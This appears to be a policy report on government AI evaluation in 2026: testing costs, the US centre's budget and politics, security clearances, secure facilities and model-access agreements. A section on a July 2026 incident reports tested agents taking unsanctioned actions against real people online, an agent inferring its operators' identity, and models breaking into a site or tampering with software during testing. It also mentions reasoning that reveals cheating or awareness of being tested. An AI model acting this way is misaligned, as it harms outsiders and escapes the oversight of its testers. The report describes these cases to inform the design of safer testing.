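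Trials without a laboratory are easier to arrange. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds, who answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training, most of whom did a single computer task. Such a study can't show whether someone can keep cells alive. In AISI's trial of written laboratory instructions, AI raised the odds of success nearly fivefold. Active Site's trial involved different people and tasks, but the contrast between the results is a reason not to treat a good written plan as proof that its author could carry it out.

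### Ways to spend less

The easiest saving is to stop repeating a test once the answer is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, free software that AISI has released for this. After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true score. It stops the test when the interval is narrow enough (by default, when a 97% interval spans less than 5 percentage points) or when more data has stopped narrowing it. Because a single success on a dangerous task can matter a lot, optstop requires much more evidence when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

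Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, most with 200 questions repeated ten times each. It would have cut the number of trials by 57–97%, and by 59–84% on pass-or-fail questions, while changing scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. If the savings in the hacking example matched those on pass-or-fail questions, its $46,800 cost would fall to between $7,500 and $19,200.

The savings may not carry over to long agent runs, because Pilditch tested only question sets and writing tasks, and warns that smaller tests leave less to cut. For a model that passes half the time, even 780 independent runs would give an interval nearly 8 points wide, so the first rule would never stop the test. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests trying the software on finished results first. That costs nothing and would show how much the software would have saved on any particular suite.

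A cruder method is to skip the remaining repeats after several identical results. AISI's *Early Stopping* lists this as an option in Inspect, its testing software. It is reasonable after a run of successes but risky after a run of failures, because a model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has a 77% chance of failing the first five.

Testers can also save money by raising the token cap only where it helps. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests normally use with much larger ones. The larger budgets added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level academic questions. They added 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. The gain was also 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, because its usual budget is already as high as 16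 million tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

Ten short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt on tasks that build up over many steps. On FrontierMath and the two programming tests, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt with the same total token budget only when that total was close to the maximum tested.

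The biggest saving would come from forecasting results at large token budgets from runs at small ones, and AISI is developing methods for this. Its finding that each doubling of the budget adds a similar gain suggests measuring the success rate at several small budgets and extending the line. This could work for an average over many tasks, but it would fail on a single long one. For example, runs of The Last Ones capped at 10 million tokens would show no completions, so the line would predict none at larger budgets either. The forecast could instead use how many of the 32 steps a model finishes, though the last steps may be harder than the first.

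### What an underfunded tester would get wrong

The most likely mistake is to report that a model cannot do something when it only ran out of tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes at the smaller budget and a 3% chance at the larger one.

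Modelling a poorly funded criminal is a weak reason to keep the token budget small when an attempt on a company's network costs $60, because a criminal who can't afford that is not much of a threat. The reason is stronger for tasks that need billions of tokens, where each attempt might cost thousands of dollars and the likely attackers are states and organised gangs.

An underfunded tester would also underestimate the pace of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released in the year before AISI's July study, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third. A minister who saw only the results from the smaller budget would expect more time to prepare than the larger-budget results suggest.

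In biology, a small budget could instead lead testers to overestimate what models can do. Question sets are cheap, and models now outscore experts on many of them, so a tester who can afford nothing else may conclude that AI can turn a novice into a capable virologist. The Active Site trial found no such effect in mid-2025. But a tester who ran a smaller version of that trial and found no significant difference could easily make the opposite mistake and report that the models gave no help.

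Tests with small token budgets are still useful if the tester discloses the budget. AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token cap for tracking hacking ability over time, because without one the latest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. It states the cap and warns that the results understate what the models can do. A tester with less money can do the same, and can also publish the success rate at each budget up to the cap, which takes no extra runs. If the rate is still rising at the cap, readers will know that the score is a minimum.

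## The US centre: testing on about $10 million a year

The United States has more of the leading AI developers than any other country, but the civilian office that tests their models for the government is small. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It tests models for hacking, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on its findings.

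### Ten million dollars or fifteen

The centre's budget for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, was $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether one counts a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press (AP) also gives $10 million a year, in a story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gets $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that covered both fiscal 2025 and 2026. That period is over, so $10 million is the safer figure for the current year unless other money has replaced the loan. Both figures are for money available to the centre, not money it spent.

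Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which fits the "almost six times" in Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It is 8.8 times $10 million, while AP puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. AP's ratio would be almost exact if the British budget were £60 million, the yearly average of AISI's four-year settlement.

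The number of staff is less certain. Japan's Cabinet Office counted about 30 in 2024. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many people as the centre. If AISI has a little over 200, the centre would have fewer than 70. The budget suggests a number nearer the bottom of that range. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a $195,200 salary and related running costs. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people and $10 million for 29, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

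Salaries are not low by government standards. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000, more than AISI offered its director. But the think tank also calls federal hiring slow and notes that even middling AI specialists earn far more in industry. The centre has still attracted some very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. AP reports that others have left, without giving a number. In an office this small, a few departures could end a whole line of work.

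### Borrowed expertise

The centre has too few people to employ its own specialists in every kind of weapon. NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies among the centre's partners in designing and running tests. IFP expects the centre to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with the energy or homeland security department, because the experts already work there.

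US law allows the centre to share staff and costs in several ways. Another agency can lend it an employee and keep paying the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows temporary assignments from outside the federal government, for example from universities. Under the Economy Act, an agency that wants a model tested can pay the centre to do it. IFP considers these stopgaps that would not be enough even for the smaller of the two versions of the centre it has costed. Employers can also recall the staff they lend.

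The centre can still produce serious work quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The centre also tested how well the model resisted attempts to hijack it or get past its safeguards. NIST (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 may have resisted better than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, but warns that anyone running such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. This kind of test suits a small office best, because anyone can download the model and the centre did not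 have to negotiate for access.

### How the June order divided the work

Much of the government was unprepared for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. IFP describes a hastily assembled task force and an impromptu meeting at which the Treasury and the Federal Reserve briefed bank chiefs. Weeks after Mythos Preview came out, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still had no access to it.

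On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design a new testing process. The three agencies were to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the NSA, which handles signals intelligence and the security of secret government systems, would make the most important decision by determining which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury was also to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would share software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. CISA was to strengthen the defences of civilian agencies and help local governments, hospitals and utilities get better tools.

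The order does not name the centre. It comes closest to giving the centre a role by requiring the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The overlap is only partial, because the new process covers hacking but not biology or chemistry, so the centre and its partner agencies have no new rival on those subjects.

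Developers that choose to take part would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process to create a licence or any other compulsory approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have to build the tests.

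The voluntary framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August, a White House official told reporters (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House decided not to publish it. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror tests already under way, and Transformer had heard in July that the centre would play a "crucial" part. If both are right, the centre may do much of the practical testing while the NSA decides which models qualify. Outsiders cannot check this. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined at the end of October to release key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

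### Directors, reports and a new name

The centre's troubles in 2026 began before the order. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to that company was part of the reason. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director.

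In June the centre was told to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre still released its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and it also published results from its joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI. Both models are Chinese. The pause seems to have stopped the publication of joint tests of American models, which the centre had published before. By November, AP was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

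Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord that used the phrase (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By 12 October the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

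The change in who controls the centre matters more than its name. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 12 October, Reuters reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). On 8 November, AP quoted two former officials as saying that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

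### For and against White House control

The administration argues that these models are now a national security matter. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cyber defences while keeping the country's lead in AI. The pause on reports came amid worries that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On the planned move, a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making.

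That last point is somewhat persuasive. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the centre was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer, even though it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline. Direct access to decision-makers might make them more likely to consider the centre's results, and some people told AP that it could also bring more money.

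Critics worry that officials could soften or withhold findings to please the industry or the president. Britain's AISI is now part of the prime minister's department, and the British experience suggests that being close to the head of government need not have that effect. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal, and outsiders cannot tell who may change or withhold a result.

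Security is a good reason to keep test questions and attack methods secret, but a weaker reason to withhold results, since AISI published its results for Mythos Preview without revealing the sensitive details. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios but asked them to let the centre work alongside the agency and publish where possible. He argued that the centre's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones.

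Critics who otherwise agree on little have faulted the unpublished framework. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will not know the criteria, which companies are taking part or which partners get early access. Nolan (2026) reports complaints that Washington may be quietly deciding which developers get a head start. America's allies will also have to guess how the tests work, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and so will find the results harder to use. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has weakened the agencies it expects to oversee AI.

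The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while NIST publishes the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

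### What a larger budget would buy

Even some of the centre's critics want it to have more money, and so does OpenAI, whose models it tests. Proposals range from two to ten times its present appropriation.

| Annual budget | Proposal | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million, 2027–2032 | House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act | Slightly more of the present work, with a basis in law |
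| $26 million | IFP, limited version | Basic tests of new American and foreign models, and baseline standards |
| $27 million, 2027 | President's budget request | Faster tests of frontier models, tests of Chinese models and studies of AI progress |
| $84 million | IFP, fully equipped version | All the work on AI readiness in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | Wider duties, which could include licensing private auditors of AI models |

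The House science committee approved the $20 million bill unanimously on 25 June. The bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and wanted $100 million, but conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount. Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered an amendment and withdrew it, while Transformer's sources blame a rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill also limits how many technical experts the centre can hire. By mid-September, AI legislation had stalled, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

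IFP gives the most detailed cost breakdown. Of its $84 million, $24.6 million would go on developing tests and standards, $13.7 million on running tests and following the state of AI, $10.2 million on sharing results and shaping international standards, and $3.5 million on bringing AI experts into government. The remaining $32 million would cover management, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. The smaller version would run the core tests but do much less with the intelligence agencies.

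IFP's percentages would give computing about $6 million a year. That is plenty for hacking tests like those AISI ran in early 2026, but running a full set of week-long tasks on a single model could use up most of it. IFP also assumes that tests can last for many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who build them can move on to other work. But models have recently beaten many tests within months, so $84 million may be too little for the work IFP describes.

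The administration could find much of the money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which IFP considers roughly 70% flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take a little under a tenth of the flexible part, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and partnerships. The centre would need strict rules on such gifts, because some could come from the companies whose models it tests.

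Some lawmakers would go further and move the centre. The House bill asks for a study of moving it out of NIST, and Transformer reports informal talk of moving it to the energy, defence or state department. The main job of the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, is to promote economic growth, and that can conflict with testing the products of the country's biggest companies. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but a move would disrupt an office that has already had a difficult year.

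### What location and authority can replace

Being in the same country as the developers helped the centre get its first agreements without a large staff or budget. Companies also have a reason to cooperate with a department that can restrict exports of their models. The centre can call on intelligence agencies and weapons experts paid from other budgets. A small country with the same $10 million budget would get much less for it unless it had similar agencies and leading developers of its own.

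The centre's location and authority have done less to increase how much testing it can do. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the US centre. This is the best public evidence that the larger British team finds more, even in models made in the United States, though the companies choose what to include and the centre may have reported problems privately.

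More money would not have kept Burns in the job or prevented the pause on reports, since both were political decisions. Putting the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself protect its director or its right to publish. Congress would have to write those protections into the bill, and they would cost very little.

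## Clearances and secure test facilities: lessons from Britain and the United States

Officials who call for "secure" testing may want vetted staff, protection for state secrets, or a test environment that keeps the model from reaching the outside world. Each requires different people and spending, and having one does little to provide the others. For example, AISI runs background checks on its cyber team, but in July 2026 the agents it was testing acted against real people on the open internet.

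### Vetting and the global talent pool

Britain vets its officials at several levels, and the level AISI asks for depends on the post. *Expression of Interest*, an advert for its cyber team, requires only the baseline check but states a strong preference for people eligible for the next level up. The post advertised in *Research Scientist*, on AISI's strategic awareness work, pays up to £145,000 and requires Security Clearance and a willingness to go through Developed Vetting. The residence periods in the table come from AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

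| British check | What it is for | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline personnel security standard | Identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record | No set period |
| Counter Terrorism Check (CTC) | Posts that could be useful to terrorists | 2 years or more |
| Security Clearance (SC) | Regular access to Secret material | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to Top Secret material | 10 years or more |

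The residence rules cause the longest delays. A researcher who moved to London in January 2027 would usually become eligible for SC in 2029 and for DV in 2037. For at least one engineering post, AISI has listed five years as the normal residence period for SC. Even under a two-year rule, a newcomer in one of AISI's 24-month posts would become eligible for SC at about the time the job ended. Vetting then adds to the wait. In both Britain and the United States, it commonly takes months for the highest clearances because investigators interview the applicant and people who know them.

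These rules conflict with AISI's aim, as the Civil Service Commission describes it, of recruiting the best people in the world. AISI therefore requires vetting only where a post needs it. It can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsor their visas, while its non-technical staff have to meet the normal civil service nationality rules. As a result, some engineers can build a test but not see the secret parts of it. That can work only if a few of the cleared staff are good enough engineers to turn the secret material into a test.

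American rules are stricter. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, though agencies can give foreigners limited access for a particular purpose. The general levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the Energy Department has two of its own, L and Q, for information about nuclear weapons. It is unclear which of these the US centre's own staff hold. The centre can avoid some of the delay by borrowing people who already have clearances. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may take part in its tests, and they regularly give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. Any country with a defence laboratory could do the same, which would be much faster than clearing a new team.

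### Why marking an answer can require secrets

Whoever marks a model's answer about a nuclear weapon has to know whether the answer would work. A physicist without a clearance could check the published science but could not tell whether a missing step was trivial or had once held up a weapons programme for years. They might dismiss a dangerous answer as incomplete, or raise the alarm over one that would not work. The marking scheme is sensitive too, because a list of correct answers would amount to weapons instructions, as would a transcript of a test that the model passed.

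Biology tests depend less on secrets, because universities and hospitals study dangerous germs openly. Secret information mainly helps testers understand what past weapons programmes tried and what particular groups can do now. Marking hacking tests requires the least secret information, because anyone can check whether the model captured the flag. Intelligence helps testers judge how much a success matters, for instance whether hostile states could already do the same without AI. It also helps them copy the defences of a real government network.

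A test of a closed model normally sends every question to the developer's computers, so a government that used classified questions would be disclosing them to the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers and developers both have information to protect, and finds that existing and proposed methods for secure testing rarely consider the testers' privacy.

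The American solution is to bring the model into a classified environment. The clearest public example involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

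President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2024, told the Energy Department to make such testing routine. It gave the department, working mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to start developing rapid tests of whether models could add to nuclear and radiological risks. The plan included systems for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, and an interface for experts to probe a model by hand.

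It is harder to tell how much classified testing goes on now. NIST says the centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments", but its announcement does not report that any such test has taken place. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network (NNSA, 2025). The laboratory uses them for research, not safety testing, but its work shows that a developer can install a leading closed model on a government's classified system. The June 2026 executive order added a classified set of hacking tests. In August, the deputy director of the NSA would not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

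### What a state without weapons programmes can test

Most countries have never built a nuclear weapon, so they have nobody who can reliably judge whether a detailed answer about building one is correct. A bigger budget for an AI institute would not change this. Engineers from the nuclear power industry could check the parts that overlap with their own work, such as handling radioactive material, but not weapon design. A country without a large intelligence service would similarly struggle to judge whether a model gives a particular hostile group something new.

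A tester without access to classified information can still use unclassified stand-ins, such as questions about the published science that a weapon-maker would have to master first. If a model fails those questions, it probably can't manage the secret steps either. If it passes, the tester learns very little about whether it can manage them. These tests have become less useful since the best models began to beat experts on open chemistry and biology questions, because a good score no longer helps much in judging the risk.

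A tester can also measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and how long it takes to get round the refusal, without knowing whether the eventual answer is right. This shows fairly well how easily the safeguards break, but not how much harm would follow, since a model that answers immediately but incorrectly is not very dangerous. Laboratory trials can use harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. For hacking, substitutes are nearly as good as real targets, because a simulated company network requires no secret information.

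Specialists with secret knowledge could also put some of it into a tool for others to use. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* describes joint work by the NNSA and Anthropic on software that detects when an AI model gives out knowledge that could help misuse nuclear weapons technology. If the NNSA let allies run such a tool, the allies could count how often a model triggered it without seeing the secret information behind it. But they would have to trust the NNSA's judgement of what to flag, and anyone with the tool could try questions on it to learn what it does and doesn't flag.

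### The incident of July 2026

None of this would have prevented the incident at AISI in July 2026. The institute was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

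AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one connected episode and the developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI is also still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

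The agents used an internet connection that AISI had left open so they could download tools. None tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated system it ran in. AISI had judged the open connection an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made things worse by making the task appear impossible within the rules. Agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so fixing the mistake would not have been enough.

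AISI was not alone. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July. In September AISI reported that a next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, made more frequent unsanctioned attempts in simulations than earlier OpenAI models to tamper with software that others rely on.

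Weak containment can also expose secrets. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken steps to prevent this. An agent that can learn this much about its testers and also has a way to send data out threatens any classified material on the same system.

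### What the October changes imply for cost

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, about nine weeks later, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. Several AISI teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ), had tightened control over what agents can reach on the internet, added monitoring of tests as they run, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. AISI described this as the first phase of the work.

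The largest cost was probably staff time. If ten people had spent the whole nine weeks on it, at AISI's average budget of £330,000 per employee, their time would have cost about £570,000. The pause was also a problem because new models kept coming out while the most demanding tests were on hold.

Live monitoring adds a running cost, but the computing part is small. A monitor needs to read only the new text at each step, not the history that the agent resends. Under the assumptions that made a 50-million-token run cost as much as 10.5 million fresh tokens, reading the new text once would add nearly half to the computing bill, or about a tenth if the monitoring model cost a fifth as much per token. For the $7,800 set of hacking tests, that is an extra $700 to $3,700.

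Staff to respond to alerts cost far more. The unsanctioned actions began on Saturday 25 July, and AISI's staff discovered them the following Tuesday. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least five employees, which would cost about £420,000 a year at DSIT's average staff cost. A small institute could save most of that by having software stop a run when something looks wrong, or by running its riskiest tests only in office hours, but either would slow the testing down.

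Many other precautions are cheap. *Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian government in November 2026, advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it few permissions and passwords that expire quickly, and to practise an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. AISI had not told its agents to keep away from real people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. Adding them would be sensible, but they can't replace a technical barrier. A country can build such barriers without a clearance system or secret knowledge, so containment is the part of secure testing that newcomers can most easily copy.

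### Why developers ask about security first

Developers have their own reasons to care about a tester's security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of letting outsiders test a closed model. A tester, or someone who has broken into the tester's systems, might steal the model, use its answers to copy its abilities, tamper with it, or find and spread a way past its safeguards. Confidential material might leak by accident, someone might steal the tester's passwords, and access might stay open after the test ends.

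The report is from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the work. It covers private evaluators rather than governments, but most of the risks are the same. According to the report, these risks are poorly mapped, so developers restrict access and testers lack the information they need. Developers also have a commercial interest in restricting access, so a government shouldn't assume that security is the real reason every time they cite it.

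The security a government needs depends on the access it asks for. If it sends questions to the model over the internet, the developer keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters), and the main dangers are stolen passwords and leaks about an unreleased product. Strict account controls and limiting access to a few named staff address most of these risks. A version with its safeguards off needs more protection, because a criminal who got into the tester's account could use it to attack others. Running the weights on the government's own machines requires the most protection, because anyone who copied them would have the model permanently. The European Commission had such problems in 2026 when it looked for a secure way to use Mythos.

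### Whether allies accept each other's clearances

A clearance from one country can count in another, but not automatically. Allies sign agreements to protect each other's classified information. Under these agreements, a visitor's government confirms the clearance, and the host government decides whether the visitor needs to see the material. The host can still restrict a document to its own citizens. Japan introduced a clearance system for sensitive economic information in 2025, partly because its companies were missing out on work with allies that required a clearance.

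Nuclear weapons information is harder to share. American law allows the government to pass it to another country only under a special agreement. Britain has had one since 1958, but most American allies have nothing comparable. An Australian or Japanese tester with the highest clearance at home would therefore be unlikely to see the marking scheme for an American test of an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

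The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes also covers sharing access to models and exchanging expert staff, according to AISI. Such exchanges are easier when each government trusts the other's vetting, but that trust does not oblige either to share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI's staff, whose clearances had not changed since the month before.

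### Does secrecy make the tests worse?

Critics say secret testing shuts out good testers and hides bad work. They are right about the first, but governments can limit the damage. Many of the best AI researchers are foreigners or don't want to wait months for a clearance. A government that required DV for every post would lose most of them and gain little, because most hacking tests and question sets contain no secrets. AISI's approach of setting the level of vetting for each post is better, as long as it doesn't raise the requirements whenever something goes wrong.

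The second complaint is more serious, because a secret test might be too easy or have too small a token budget, and few people would be able to notice. The Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify. People should be just as cautious about secret test results.

Secrecy about the process has already reduced trust in the American programme. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that lawmakers were criticising the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that Protect Democracy had sued over the testing framework, amid allegations that the administration could be using it to hide corruption. The allegations are unproven,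 but the agencies cannot easily refute them while they keep the framework secret.

AISI disclosed its own mistakes in the July incident and notified the people affected, which is a point in favour of government testers. But that test was unclassified, and some of the people it could have harmed were members of the public, who might have spoken up anyway. The public might never hear of a similar failure in a classified programme.

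A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish the number of attempts, the token budget and the margin of error. It can also have a second cleared team, from another agency or an ally, repeat a sample of the tests. For nuclear questions, an agency such as the NNSA could give the same models a classified test and an unclassified stand-in, then publish how closely the scores agree. Outsiders would learn how far to trust the stand-in, and countries that can't see the classified test could use the stand-in instead.

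## Access agreements and the two interruptions of 2026

Vetted staff and secure computers are of little use until a developer provides access to a model. Neither Britain nor the United States has a law requiring developers to do this, so both governments rely on voluntary agreements. These agreements differ in how much access they give to a model, and only part of their contents is public. They also depend on the US government, which interrupted foreign testers' work with American developers twice in 2026.

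### What each level of access can show

Developers and testers have no shared definition of "adequate" access, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't define it either. Adequate access is easier to define by starting from the conclusion a tester hopes to reach.

| Access | What testers can conclude |
|---|---|
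| Ordinary paid use | What a customer can do with the model, and how well its safeguards hold |
| Early access | The same, while the developer can still fix problems before release |
| Safeguards removed | Something close to the most the model can do |
| Internal reasoning | Clues to why the model acted as it did, such as whether it suspected a test |
| Weights | What a thief could make of the model by retraining it, and what happens inside it as it works |
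| Developer staff | Whether an odd result comes from the model, its safeguards or a fault in the test |

Paid access is enough for most question sets, but refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Removing the safeguards solves most of that problem. NIST reports that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards for its national security tests.

Early access mainly gives time to prepare. A minister told the House of Lords that after AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ahead of their release in June 2026, the government and the National Cyber Security Centre advised companies and regulators on how to prepare, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. But a test before release can't establish how a model will perform in real use. RUSI notes that developers admit that many of their evaluations are harmless stand-ins and that scores vary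 with the scaffold.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can reveal that a model planned to cheat, or that it behaved well because it thought someone was testing it. But the text can also leave out what actually drove the answer. Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to work with AISI on ways to monitor this reasoning, and to share proprietary models, data and ideas.

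Developer staff can tell testers how the safeguards work and where they are likely to be weak. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how AISI and the US centre used deep access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems to attack their safeguards, work that the companies reported in October 2025. Ticong reported that Anthropic had also given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development. Testers who see successive versions can check whether a repair worked, which they cannot do with a single test just before launch.

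### What the published agreements contain

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific of Britain's published agreements. Google DeepMind will give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, and the two will exchange information on what the models can do and on signs that AI progress is speeding up. Most of the document covers other subjects, such as a version of Google's Gemini model for English schools. It also provides that taking part will neither help nor harm Google's bids for government contracts.

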